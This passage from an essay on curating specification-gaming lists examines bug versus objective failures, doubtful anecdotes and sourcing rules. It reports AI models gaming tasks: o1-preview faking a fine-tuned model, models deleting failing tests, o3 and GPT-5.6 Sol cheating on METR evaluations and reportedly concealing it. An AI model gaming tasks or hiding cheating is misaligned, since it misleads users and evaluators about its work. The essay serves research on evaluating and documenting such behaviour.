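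The argument against mixing software bugs with failures of the objective is that the list is meant to support the claim that objectives are hard to write. A critic can reply to the aircraft example that the objective was fine and the error was in the arithmetic, which programmers know how to fix. If a large share of the examples are like this, the length of the list exaggerates the evidence for the claim.

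People can often fix objectives as well as bugs, which weakens the usual form of this objection, that bugs are fixable. Ellefsen and colleagues stopped their networks from exploiting the order of food and poison by shuffling it. GenProg's users got properly repaired programs after changing the fitness function or banning certain tricks. Fixing a bug also doesn't always solve the problem. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon, and the algorithm put all the atoms on the same point. After the physicists patched their energy model, the next run broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

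Krcah had a similar problem, but his mistake was in the objective. He was trying to evolve jumping creatures and scored them by the height of their centre of gravity, but some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by the height of the block that had started closest to the ground, and got creatures that kicked their long, pole-like bodies into the air and toppled over head first. So neither software bugs nor failures of the objective are reliably easy to fix.

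A better reason to separate software bugs from failures of the objective is that people find them in different ways. A huge braking force that registers as zero is wrong whatever the simulator is for, and a programmer can test for it without knowing about aircraft carriers. The Lego reward contains no such error, and only someone who knows that the designers wanted a stack can see what is wrong with it. The designers failed to put that knowledge into the objective, which makes failures like this much better evidence than software bugs are that human intentions are hard to write down.

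The boundary still isn't sharp. Lehman and colleagues classified the carbon atoms example as a misspecified fitness function and the aircraft example as unintended debugging, although in both a physical model gave a wrong answer in an extreme case and that wrong answer scored highly. They may have distinguished the two cases because the energy model supplied the fitness function directly. A clearer example from the same group is an optical system that outperformed two designs thought likely to be optimal by a factor of two. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

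### The word "gaming"

"Gaming" suggests a player who knows what the rules are for. An article in Communications of the ACM distinguishes gaming the system from crime because gaming involves opportunism rather than malicious intent, but even opportunism requires awareness of an opportunity. Feldt's algorithm had no concept of aircraft. *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021) makes the same point about hacking, that an AI will think outside the box because "it won't have a conception of the box".

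The word can also suggest that the machine is at fault when a person wrote the wrong objective. Krakovna and colleagues attribute these behaviours to misspecification of the task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm", and add that gaming is a good sign for people who develop such algorithms. So the disagreement about the older examples is mostly about tone. It would become substantive if someone cited the boat race as evidence that AI systems are inclined to cheat, because the boat had no concept of an honest race.

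The word may fit language models better, since they were trained on a lot of text about rules and cheating. But it's often unclear what they were optimising.

### Cheating without a known reward

*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum post from the period of reasoning models, distinguishes two meanings of the term. "Misspecified-reward exploitation" happens in training, when a model earns high reward for behaviour its developers would have preferred not to reward. Diagnosing it requires knowing the model, the reward function that trained it and what the developers wanted. "Task gaming" is cheating on a task set in a prompt. For example, METR, which evaluates AI models, asked models to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it did. After a few failed attempts, OpenAI's o1-preview changed the script to copy the reference model and add random noise to the weights,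 so that the model would appear to have been fine-tuned.

Faulty training rewards and cheating at tasks often occur together, because training may reward cheating on tests, but either can happen alone. A model whose training rewards flattery may become a flatterer without cheating at any task. Models have also learned to game tasks from training in which every label was correct, and from reading documents about reward hacking. So a deployed model's cheating doesn't show that its training reward was wrong. The post mentions a paper that explains specification gaming with examples from training, then demonstrates it with language models that cheat at chess, without examining their training. Readers could easily mistake this for a finding about the training.

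This affects the second of the four questions. For the boat race, the score is the reward that trained the agent, but for o1-preview, the known score is the running time mentioned in the task, and nobody outside OpenAI can say what reward led to the behaviour. An entry should make clear which kind of score it refers to. The usual definition of specification gaming also fits less well here, because a model that deletes failing tests after the user writes "don't cheat" hasn't satisfied the literal specification.

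A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* questioned these newer distinctions, citing a system that rewrote code so that a cost function returned unnaturally small values. This looked like hacking the reward, but also like gaming the instruction to make the function return a low value, so the commenter thought the line between them "might not be very natural". The reply was to draw the causal chain and ask where the system intervened on it. This method also works for the master list. The Lego agent actually did what the bonus rewarded, Feldt's algorithm corrupted a calculation used to produce the score, and one of GenProg's programs deleted the files containing the right answers.

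### Sorting the archived copy

The table sorts all 62 entries in the archived copy by the four questions and the test for bugs. It relies on the entries' descriptions, and on Lehman and colleagues where they describe the same case.

| Result | Entries | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Badly chosen objective or test | 23 | Bicycle, Boat race, CycleGAN, Mushrooms, Dying to Teleport, Falling creatures, Pole vaulting, Football, Lego stacking, Line following robot, Long legs, Minitaur, Oscillator, Overkill, Pancake, Pinball, Playing dumb, Program repair (sorting), Road Runner, Roomba, Soccer, Tetris, Timing attack |
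| Fault in a learned reward | 6 | Goal classifiers, Hero, Montezuma (reward model), Pong, Private Eye, Robot hand |
| Fault in a learned model of the environment | 2 | Model-based planner, World Models |
| Implementation bug | 18 | Aircraft landing, Ceiling, Clapping, Floor collisions, Self-intersection, Twitching, Half Cheetah, Carbon superposition, Montezuma's Revenge (room), Player Disappearance, both Q\*bert entries, Sonic, Strategy game, Text generator, Tic-tac-toe, Walking up walls, Wall Sensor Stack |
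| Unclear or mixed | 8 | Block moving, Eurisko (authorship), Go pass, Gripper, Hide-and-seek, Montezuma's Revenge (key), Program repair (files), Running gaits |
| Fails the four questions | 5 | Eurisko (fleet), Suffocation, Indolent Cannibals, Logic gate, Superweapons |

Someone else would classify a few of these entries differently. "Overkill", about an agent that repeatedly kills the same enemy for a small reward, could be poor play. In "Mushrooms", "Timing attack" and "Playing dumb", the weakness was in the data or the test conditions rather than the score itself. Of the 14 entries sourced through Lehman and colleagues, 11 are classified here as they classified them. The exceptions are the entries on the carbon atoms, the gripper and GenProg's deleted files.

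The unclear cases are unclear for different reasons. "Hide-and-seek" combines several behaviours. Some exploit the physics, but running away endlessly with a box results from a missing penalty for leaving the play area. The deleted files could mean that the test program was faulty or that it needed protection. The organisers of the running contest may not have objected to the simulated skeleton hopping.

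Of the five that fail, "Suffocation" and "Indolent Cannibals" are about simulated creatures that evolved simply by surviving, so there was no score to get wrong. Adrian Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell two signals apart and got one, though it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory. Lehman and colleagues classify it as a valid solution. Lenat wanted to win a tournament and did, so his fleet counts as gaming only if the relevant designers are the people who wrote the tournament's rules.

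Bugs account for 18 of the 62 entries (29%), or 26 if every unclear case is also a bug. Nine of the 18 bugs are in simulators, seven are in video games, one is in the tic-tac-toe opponents, and one is in the text generator's reward code.

The claim that objectives are hard to get right is supported by 29 entries, a little under half of the list. Of these, 23 have a badly chosen objective or test, and six have a faulty learned reward. Krakovna's argument from numbers still holds, since 29 loopholes are far too many to dismiss one at a time. But a writer who cites "around 60 examples" for that claim overstates the number of supporting entries by roughly a factor of two. The six learned rewards are also less varied than they look, because they come from only three research projects.

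The bugs better support a different claim, that an optimiser will find software faults the developers don't know about. Even the original developers of Q\*bert hadn't known about the blinking platforms, although people had been playing the game for decades. That entry is more relevant than the boat race to concerns about AI agents and insecure software.

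## Deciding whether to keep, flag or remove a doubtful entry

Some entries are still doubtful after every check. The list's editor may be unable to find out whether an experiment happened, or people may agree that it happened but disagree about the cause. The editor then has five choices.

| Choice | What speaks for it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it unchanged | It takes no work, and some doubts are trivial | Readers trust the entry as much as any other |
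| Keep it with a note | Readers see the example and the doubt together | People copy the entry without the note, and it still adds to the total |
| Move it to a separate list | People can count and quote the main list safely, and anyone can follow up the lead | Someone has to maintain two lists, and people may cite the second as if it were the first |
| Remove it with a record | Anyone who meets the story elsewhere can find out why it isn't in the list | Writing the record takes time, and people who skim it may remember only the story |
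| Remove it silently | The list stays short | Someone submits the story again, and readers can't tell a removal from an oversight |

Editors will be tempted to keep a doubtful entry unchanged or remove it without explanation, because neither requires them to write anything, but both leave readers unaware of the doubt.

### The key in Montezuma's Revenge

The master list has one visible entry with a note. The entry concerns an agent that OpenAI trained to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge using a single recording of a human player. *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) explains that the agent first practised from points near the end of the recording. Each time it matched or beat the human in at least 20% of its attempts, the researchers moved the starting point back a little, until it could play from the beginning. Its reward was the game's score, and it reached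 74,500 points against the human's 71,500.

The claim that a key reappears is in the README file for the code, not in the main text of that post. In a caption to a clip of the agent playing, OpenAI attributes the higher score to extra diamonds and adds that the agent learned to exploit "a flaw in the emulator", the program that imitates the Atari console, to make a key reappear. The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* repeats this claim. The bracketed note after it, that the key may be intentional, links to a discussion on Hacker News.

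The note is useful because it identifies a specific doubt and points to a forum thread with the reasons for it. It is also in the description, so anyone who copies the whole cell copies the doubt too. But it has no date and doesn't include what evidence would settle the question. If the forum thread disappears, readers won't be able to see the reasons for the doubt.

The key's return could be a bug in the emulator, a bug in the original game, or an intended feature. Someone could repeat the agent's moves on an old Atari console, and if the key came back there too, the emulator didn't cause it. To tell a bug in the game from a feature, they would have to ask the developers or study the game's code. If the developers meant the key to come back, the agent was playing well and the entry doesn't belong in the list.

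### What "possible" can mean

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen labels two cases "Possible", both about programs that detect skin cancer, and calls a third "a possible case", each because of a different doubt.

Winkler and colleagues found that a commercial program was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if a doctor had highlighted it with a purple marker. Branwen accepts the result but doubts that it shows a fault. Doctors highlight the lesions that worry them, so the ink is a useful clue, and the program's training images included it. A trial in several hospitals that followed up every patient would show whether the ink makes the program less accurate in practice.

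The second case comes from a press report that a program had learned to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer. Dermatologists tend to use rulers only on lesions that concern them. The researchers' paper doesn't mention this problem, and Branwen couldn't tell how they had noticed it or what they did about it. In the third case, Wu and Zhang claimed to identify criminals from ID photographs, but later admitted that most of the photographs of non-criminals came from the websites of organisations such as law firms. Their program may have learned to tell the two kinds of photograph apart, though Branwen knew of no direct replication that had tested this.

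The label "possible" works here because Branwen explains each doubt in a paragraph. A spreadsheet column that marked some entries "possible" would lose most of that information.

Branwen handles Alex Irpan's three second-hand stories differently, reproducing them with Irpan's warning. One is about the robot arm that slammed the table. Another came from a coworker whose agent had to navigate a room. If the agent walked out of bounds, the attempt ended without a penalty. Penalties inside the room were common and rewards were hard to get, so the agent learned to leave at once and finish with zero reward.

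Irpan heard the third story in a talk. A simulated robot hand was supposed to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail, and its reward depended on how far the nail went in. The hand punched the nail in without using the hammer. The researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the hand then picked it up and threw it at the nail.

Irpan's warning comes in a separate paragraph after all three stories, so someone who copies only the hammer story, which is the funniest, will probably omit it. An editor who wants to keep such stories should put "second-hand" in the same sentence as each one.

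### The tank story as an incident

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI systems, includes the tank story as incident 29. The description in that entry, *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*, begins "A potentially apocryphal story", so readers see the doubt immediately.

The other fields treat the story as a real event. They name the United States government as the system's alleged developer and deployer, and as the party it harmed. They date the incident to 20 September 2011, and the field for whether this is an estimate contains "No". According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Thom Blake wrote on that date that the story was "probably apocryphal" and that he hadn't been able to track it down. Whoever filled in the date probably took it from his remark.

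An automatic classifier also placed the incident in the category for AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones. It labeled the timing "Pre-deployment", although another field lists the government as the system's deployer.

The editors have attached three reports to the entry on the tank story. One is Branwen's article, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The title identifies the story as a legend, but the excerpt in the database consists almost entirely of versions of the story, some with their paragraphs in reverse order. It ends before Branwen's conclusion, so readers have to follow the link to find the debunking. Another report is about an unrelated space mission.

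In AI Incident Database (2022), the database's editors list six incidents that they had downgraded to "issues" after changing their definition of an incident. They give each one a description, a reason for the downgrade and a list of the reports formerly attached to it. For a neural network that wrote bad Christmas carols, the reason given is "Was designed to be humorous and is in fact humorous." They downgraded an attack on Tesla's lane recognition because researchers had found a weakness but nobody had reported any real-world harm.

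This is a good model for removing entries while keeping a record, because it takes only a sentence or two per entry and readers can disagree with the reasons. But the editors didn't downgrade any of the six for being untrue. They named the tank story as a candidate for later downgrading because it "may be apocryphal", and it was still listed as an incident in 2026. Moving it to the issues wouldn't quite fit either, because it probably didn't happen, and the six issues are mostly real events or findings that didn't cause the kind of harm an incident requires.

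The AI Incident Database's *United States Government* still lists the story among the incidents in which the government developed and deployed the system, and again among those that harmed the government. The words "potentially apocryphal" appear there too, but anyone who only counts the incidents will include it.

### The plan that starved two of the crew

The space mission story in the tank record also appears on Branwen's page, in a shorter version credited to "iand675", apparently a username. In Branwen's summary, a program planning a NASA mission to Mars had to maximize the total person-days of survival from the available food, water and electricity. The best plan killed two thirds of the crew and kept the survivor alive as long as possible.

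The fuller text in AI Incident Database's *Tales from the Trenches* (2016) gives a different objective. A genetic algorithm had to divide supplies among three crew members so that "one or more" of them survived for as many days as possible. Its plans improved from 300 days to 350 and then 375, then jumped to around 900. The team found that the algorithm immediately withheld food and water from two people and gave everything to the third. When they required it to keep the whole crew alive, the result settled at 350 days.

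The difference matters because a program that maximised person-days, as in Branwen's version, would have rejected the plan that starved two of the crew. If all three people survived for 375 days, as the story seems to imply, the total would be 1,125 person-days. Starving two so that the third survived for 900 days would give little more than 900. An editor who copied Branwen's summary would therefore add an impossible example to the list, even if the experiment happened as the longer text describes.

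The longer text mentions neither NASA nor Mars. It begins "His team" but never names the man, so the writer is reporting somebody else's work. Its title is also misleading, because it belongs to a session at a game developers' conference. GDC Vault's *Tales From the Trenches* describes the session as short, personal examples of AI development going wrong. The text comes from Lobsters, a site where people post links and comment on them, so it is probably a reader's comment on the session, and citing it by title would wrongly credit the speakers.

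### What the archived copy leaves out

The archived copy of the master list does not include Irpan's three stories or the space mission. All four are second-hand, which might suggest that Krakovna had an unwritten rule against hearsay. The table compares them with four other examples from Branwen's page.

| Example | Source on Branwen's page | In the archived copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Irpan's three stories | A coworker, a friend and a talk, none of them named | No |
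| Space mission | iand675 | No |
| Program that wrote gibberish summaries to match phrases in a reference text | Paper by Paulus and colleagues, 2017 | No |
| Self-driving car, rewarded for speed, that spun in circles | Matt Kelcey | No |
| Timing attack | Hacker News comment | Yes |
| Roomba | Custard Smingleigh | Yes |

Both entries credited to Irpan's blog post link to papers, while the hearsay from the same post is missing from the list. This is the best evidence that the list follows a sourcing rule. Perhaps Krakovna wanted a source that named whoever had run the system, which would also exclude the space mission example.

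But the example from Paulus and colleagues has a paper and named authors, and it is missing too, so a missing example was not necessarily rejected. The list also includes entries with weak sources, such as the press article about superweapons. Three of the four missing stories come from one post, so their absence may reflect a single decision.

There are more ordinary explanations. Perhaps nobody submitted the stories, or Branwen added the space mission after Krakovna went through the page. She may also have thought some were too similar to entries she already had. The table story resembles "Block moving", and the agent that leaves the room resembles the one in "Road Runner", which kills itself to avoid a harder level. Asking Krakovna would be the quickest way to find out.

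There is no published record of entries that she has removed or corrected. The note on the Montezuma's Revenge key is the only correction marked in the archived copy. The copy contains no explanation for the missing entry that the Kottke blog quoted in 2018. Its Git history, which would include any later changes to the file, shows only that somebody added the whole file at once, with no deletions.

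Without a change log, readers can't find out how many submissions Krakovna has rejected, or whether she removed an entry because it was false, because it didn't fit the definition, or by accident. They also can't tell whether an error in an old copy is still in the live list. Online spreadsheets usually keep earlier versions, but normally only people with editing rights can see them. Outsiders could save copies every few months and compare them to see which rows had disappeared, but they still wouldn't know why the rows were removed.

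A change log would help readers judge the entries that remain. If a list of a hundred entries had ten recorded removals for false stories, readers would know that somebody was checking and have a rough idea of how often submissions are wrong. If a list had no recorded removals, readers couldn't tell whether it had no false entries or nobody had checked.

### Does it matter whether the story is true?

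Not everyone thinks doubtful stories need this much care. Fraser (1998) wrote that the truth of the tank story "doesn't really matter" because it perfectly illustrated the biggest problem with neural networks, that nobody could analyse one with more than a few dozen neurons.

Other people have told the same story to make different points. Three chemists used it to show that training data must be representative. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus used it to argue that a network must share much of the human brain's structure and experience to generalise as people do. Marvin Minsky admired how clever the network was. An invented story is easier to reuse this way because anyone can adjust the details to suit the lesson. Fraser's version doesn't fit his own lesson very well, since someone in it looks at the photographs and works out what the network had learned.

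In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen argues against telling stories that we know aren't true. Fraser's question was slightly different, because Fraser only suspected that the tank story was false, and Branwen's long search for a source came later. Branwen thinks discussions of AI already rely too much on fiction. The tank story also teaches nothing about how common or serious biased data is, and gives researchers nothing to test their tools on. It may even make people complacent by suggesting that AI systems are toys whose failures are funny and easy to spot.

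Who is right depends on what the list is for. If the aim is to show that something can happen, Fraser has a point, because some stories support an argument that holds even if the event never happened. For example, if the agent that had to navigate a room can expect to lose ten points by staying, and leaving ends the attempt with zero, then leaving is the best policy under that reward, whether or not the coworker's agent ever found it. An editor could include this as a worked example labeled hypothetical. The hammer story, however, depends on what a simulated hand could physically do, so someone would have to run the experiment to show that it can happen.

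Fraser's argument fails if people use the list to estimate how often something happens, because each false entry then adds to the count, as the tank story does for the US government. Branwen's point about frequency also applies to true stories, because one real accident doesn't show how common such accidents are. Measurements are more useful. Torralba and Efros (2011), whose work Branwen discusses, trained a program to recognise cars in one collection of images and tested it on another, where its performance fell from 57% to 36%. That is a serious loss, but less severe than the failure in the usual tank story, where the network does no better than chance on new photographs.

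Fraser's case looks strongest for teaching, because the tank story is easy to remember, but some true stories teach the same lesson. Branwen quotes Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher whose students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol. They photographed one box at a time, each containing a single class, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier performed surprisingly well, but a map of the parts of the image it used showed that it relied on the bubbles, not the insects.

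Dietterich wrote that he was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". So he knew the tank story and made the mistake anyway. One case doesn't prove that the story is useless for teaching, and the story may have helped him understand what had gone wrong. But his own account is at least as good for a lecture, because it is first-hand, gives a clear cause, and ends with practical advice to randomise the order even if you don't know what you are controlling for.

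Branwen's page also contains a partial counterexample to the claim that the tank story doesn't help researchers. Henderson and Rothe quoted the story to explain why they had built a tool that shows which parts of an image matter to a network, but they still needed a real network to test the tool on. When they tested it with a picture of a tank, covering the sky made little difference, but covering the tank's treads did.

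A story can still do harm when it comes with a warning that it may be untrue. Defense One's *Neural nets find niche* (2008) describes how the US military had become averse to neural networks. One researcher still worked on them but avoided the term when discussing funding. The article explains that sceptics point to failures of neural networks to hold down financial support, then tells the tank story, warning that it might be apocryphal. The article doesn't show that the story lost anyone a grant, but it uses the story as an example of a failure, and a reader who accepts the warning is left without that example.

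### A rule, and two entries

The following rule keeps doubtful stories available without letting them pass as evidence:

1. Work out what the doubt is about. It could be whether the behaviour happened, what caused it, or whether it counts as specification gaming.
2. If a few hours' work could settle it, do that first.
3. If somebody who saw the behaviour has described it, and the doubt is about the cause or the definition, keep the entry with a dated note. The note should explain what would settle the question.
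4. If there is no first-hand account but there is still someone to ask, move the entry to a separate list of unconfirmed stories.
5. If the story turns out to be false, or a thorough search finds no first-hand account, remove it and record why. Do the same if the behaviour turns out not to be specification gaming.

Anyone who counts entries in support of a claim should leave out those with a doubt that affects it.

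The doubt about the Montezuma's Revenge entry is over why the key reappears. OpenAI ran the agent and published a clip, so the third step applies and the entry stays. A better note would read, "OpenAI blames the emulator, but the game's designers may have meant the key to reappear. Repeating the moves on an original console would show whether the emulator is the cause." The note should also have a date and a link to the README. Until someone runs that test, the entry shouldn't count as an example of a software bug. If the key turns out to be a feature, the editor should remove the entry and record the reason.

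The space mission story may never have happened. The only account is second-hand, but it includes a username to follow up, so the story belongs in the separate list. The editor should use the objective from the longer text, leave out NASA and Mars unless a source turns up for them, and note that the next step is to ask iand675 whose team it was. If that person can be found and confirms the story, ideally with the old code or output, it can move to the main list as a clear case of a badly chosen objective.

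## Writing sourcing rules for a list

Whoever added the soccer robot entry to the master list could have avoided the entry's main fault by asking who saw the robot vibrate. An editor can make such questions routine by giving the list a field for each answer. The table shows eight fields, the error each one catches, and a guess at how many minutes each takes to fill in once the source is open.

| Field | Error it catches | Minutes |
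|---|---|---|
| Who observed the behaviour | A retelling that passes for a first-hand account | 3 |
| Kind of source | A press article or talk that readers take for a paper | 1 |
| Quoted sentence and its place | A link to a document that doesn't contain the story | 10 |
| Archived copy of the source | A dead link, or a page that has changed | 2 |
| Objective as written | A reward that changed in the retelling, as in the space mission story | 8 |
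| Cause of the failure | A software bug that people cite as a badly chosen objective | 5 |
| Date last checked | An old note that readers take for current | Under 1 |
| Change log | An entry that changes or disappears without explanation | 1 |

The guesses add up to about half an hour per entry. An entry that clearly comes from a paper will take less time, but tracing one to a forum comment could mean waiting weeks for a reply.

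The observer field should allow "unknown" as an answer, because people who have to choose between first-hand and second-hand will guess. The list should state the kind of source for readers' information without using it to decide which examples to accept. A list that accepted only papers would lose the boat race example, which comes from a company's blog, but would keep "Playing dumb" despite its doubtful link to *Nature*.

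The quoted sentence takes longest to find, but it also helps readers catch small changes in a retelling. METR (2026) reported that the "detected cheating rate" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol was higher than that of any public model it had evaluated on its ReAct agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, this became the highest rate "ever recorded among all publicly tested models", which extends a comparison within METR's own tests to everyone's tests. The article also says the model covered its tracks during these tests, but METR based its remark about concealment partly on incidents that OpenAI had shared.

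Archived copies matter for first-hand sources too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has a heading for a change log above its introduction, so OpenAI evidently expects to revise it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is on both METR's website and Substack, but the Substack version has only a few of the website's examples. METR asked OpenAI's model o3 ten times whether "the first reward hacking plan in this blogpost" followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. A reader of the Substack version can't be sure which plan that was, because the website version may start with a different example.

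The objective field should contain the reward, fitness function or instruction in the source's own words. If nobody has published it, contributors should note that in the field, which is more useful than a plausible reconstruction.

To record the cause of an example, an editor can borrow a scheme from the AI Incident Database called Goals, Methods, and Failures, which classifies why systems failed. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The people who apply it save a snippet of the report, explain their choice, and label the classification "known" or "potential". Others can upgrade or downgrade the label later. Under this scheme, the cause of the reappearing key in Montezuma's Revenge would be "emulator flaw (potential)", and anyone who sorted the list by cause would see that it is uncertain.

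Two people may still classify the same case differently. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced such differences in another scheme, which classifies kinds of harm, but didn't remove them. For hard cases, two people should therefore choose a cause independently, and the entry should note any disagreement.

### Rules that incident databases use

The AI Incident Database began much as the master list did. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, traces it to "a humble spreadsheet" in 2018. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, the first links came from Yampolski and Olsson. Olsson is probably the Catherine Olsson whose examples also went into the master list. Sam Yoon, a research assistant, took search terms from these links and read the promising results on the first three pages of Google. The collection left out some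 results because they were hypothetical, academic or harmless.

The database now has much longer rules. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes a report, which is a source document, from an incident, which is the editors' own short account of what happened. Several reports can support one incident. Editors must save a report's text unchanged and write their own account in separate fields. This separation is worth copying in the master list, which puts quotations and summaries in the same column.

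The guide also ranks sources. The best is a primary public document, such as a court filing or a regulator's notice, as long as ordinary readers can open and understand it. An independent report with clear sourcing ranks second, and a specialised or local source with facts that nobody else has ranks third. Editors may use a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it, so the Roomba tweet would be allowed. They should avoid rewrites that add no reporting and screenshots whose origin nobody can trace.

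Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it. Their "60-second check" includes confirming that the title, author, date, address and text match the source, and that the editor hasn't mistaken a later article for a new event. An editor can catch a wrong date in a minute but can't read a source that quickly, so the check only works if the editor has already read it. Editors who use AI tools must open the source behind every citation, quotation, date and address the tools supply.

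These rules don't establish that a report is true. Atherton and McGregor state that the database records public allegations of harm without independently judging every claim, so its titles often contain words like "reportedly".

If later reporting undermines a central claim, editors should pause the record or revise it to show the doubt. If the evidence no longer supports the involvement of AI, they may have to reclassify or remove the record. Under the guide, editors should correct errors openly and add a note when they change which events a record covers. When they merge two records for the same company, the old address redirects to the surviving record. The editor of a smaller list can similarly give each entry a permanent number and replace any removed entry with a sentence explaining the removal, so that readers who follow an old citation can see why the entry is gone.

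When a maintainer adopts new sourcing rules, the entries already in the list stay uncorrected until someone revises them. Under the guide, dated 1 October 2026, editors should explain in a note why they used a substitute date, but the database's record of the tank story still presents a doubtful date as exact. Editors apply the guide to new and revised records by default and are supposed to clean up older ones in planned batches.

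The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that relies far more on software. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. One language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI incidents, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. The models also classify each article separately, and if those classifications disagree with the event's label, the monitor uses the most common one. Another model writes the title and summary from three articles by different outlets. The OECD warns that it doesn't independently verify the information.

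A majority vote protects the monitor against one odd article, but not against an error that every outlet copied from the same source. News outlets took the story of the drone that attacked its operator from a single conference report, so counting outlets would only have measured how far the story had spread.

The monitor's timing also makes corrections hard to handle. It collects articles for four days after an event and generates the summary when it adds the event. The OECD page describes no procedure for correcting a summary, and it says that articles published later are likely to become a separate event. A newspaper's correction a week later could therefore enter the monitor as a new incident. The page is undated and gives two figures for the monitor's output, around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. One may be left over from an older version, so anyone who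 quotes either figure should include the date they read the page.

### Why these rules fit laboratory anecdotes poorly

By default, Atherton and McGregor exclude failures that occur only in testing and have no consequences, which describes most of the master list. If an editor entered the boat race in the AI Incident Database, the field for the harmed party would be empty because nobody was harmed when the boat circled its lagoon. There would also be no field for the score, which is the most important detail in the example.

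Editors of a specification gaming list should use press articles mainly to find the researchers' own account. The people who ran a laboratory experiment are usually its only witnesses, so a reporter normally works from their paper or an interview and may get a detail wrong. Press coverage is more useful as a source on accidents, because the company involved has reasons to play down what happened, and a reporter who talks to the victims and reads the court papers adds an independent check.

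The preference for primary documents in incident databases also applies here, but behaviour in a simulation does not lead to outside records such as recall notices. The only primary document is usually the researchers' own account, and they may favour a good story. A list of laboratory anecdotes therefore needs evidence that is seldom required in accident databases, such as code, logs, recordings, and a count of how often the behaviour occurred.

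### What new entries can include

Researchers who test language models now publish some of this evidence. METR's 2025 report links to full transcripts of runs in which o3 cheated on programming and research tasks, so a reader who doubts the summary can check what the model wrote. No one can check the account of Andre and Teller's robot this way.

METR also explains how it found the cases. On RE-Bench, one of its sets of tasks, staff read the runs with unusually high scores. Where they found cheating, they read every run of that task, which turned up far more cases because many attempts to cheat had failed and left the score low. Scores on another set, HCAST, have a ceiling, so METR had a second language model flag suspicious runs for people to review. When METR tried both methods on runs by an older model, the second model found four cases and the search for high scores found three, but they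 had only two cases in common. METR therefore warns that its counts may be far too low.

The counts also vary greatly with the task. o3 cheated in 0.7% of its HCAST runs, but on one RE-Bench task it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests several possible reasons: the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench tasks, those tasks may be harder, and the software around the model was different. An entry that gives either figure without naming the tasks it came from will mislead readers. The figures also come from an earlier version of o3 than the published examples, so an editor shouldn't attach the 0.7% to any of those examples.

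For a language model, the objective field should contain the full instruction, since the wording may affect the result. On one task, METR tried four additions to the prompt and ran the model 20 times with each. Asking the model not to cheat made almost no difference, and it planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, the model planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. The instruction is not the training reward, and METR only infers that the models learned to cheat during training.

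Evaluators also have to decide what counts as cheating. On a task based on programming contests, o3 often tried to read answers that it wrongly assumed were available, and METR counted these attempts as reward hacking. METR left another task out of its tally because the models that used forbidden operations on it might have forgotten the instruction. Another evaluator could reasonably make both decisions the other way and get a different count from the same transcripts.

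Such decisions can change a result greatly. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds half of the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
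|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three cases. METR considers none of the estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. A writer could cite METR for any row, so a record of the result has to include both the number and the rule for handling cheating attempts.

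It should also include the definition. For these tests, METR counted both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallowed. The total combines the two, so someone who wants to separate them would need the individual runs.

The observer field should name anyone who could veto the account. METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The informal understanding was that they were checking for confidential material, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An entry that just said "independent evaluation" would leave out OpenAI's power to approve the post. The post is still first-hand evidence,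 and METR's disclosure makes it easier to judge.

### What checking costs

Strict rules may discourage volunteers. Someone with a good example and a link may give up when faced with eight fields, and the list depends on such people, since 20 of its first 50 examples came through the form.

The editor's time is limited too. Checking 50 entries at half an hour each would take 25 hours, which is a lot to ask of someone who maintains a spreadsheet on the side. Krakovna reported spending ten hours on the list in total. But the 20 submissions arrived over a little less than two years, or roughly one a month, so checking them as they arrived would have taken about half an hour a month. Submissions may come faster now. Checking the backlog of 62 entries in the archived copy would take 31 hours, but several people could share the work and most of it needs doing only once.

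Experience at the AI Incident Database suggests that demanding rules don't have to drive contributors away. Its form for a full report now has nine fields, and in 2024 Paeth and colleagues counted 96 named submitters and more than 3,300 reports. These figures don't show how many people gave up halfway, and the database has editors and engineers that a private spreadsheet lacks. It is also much stricter with its editors than with the public, whom it tells to submit an event even if they're unsure it qualifies.

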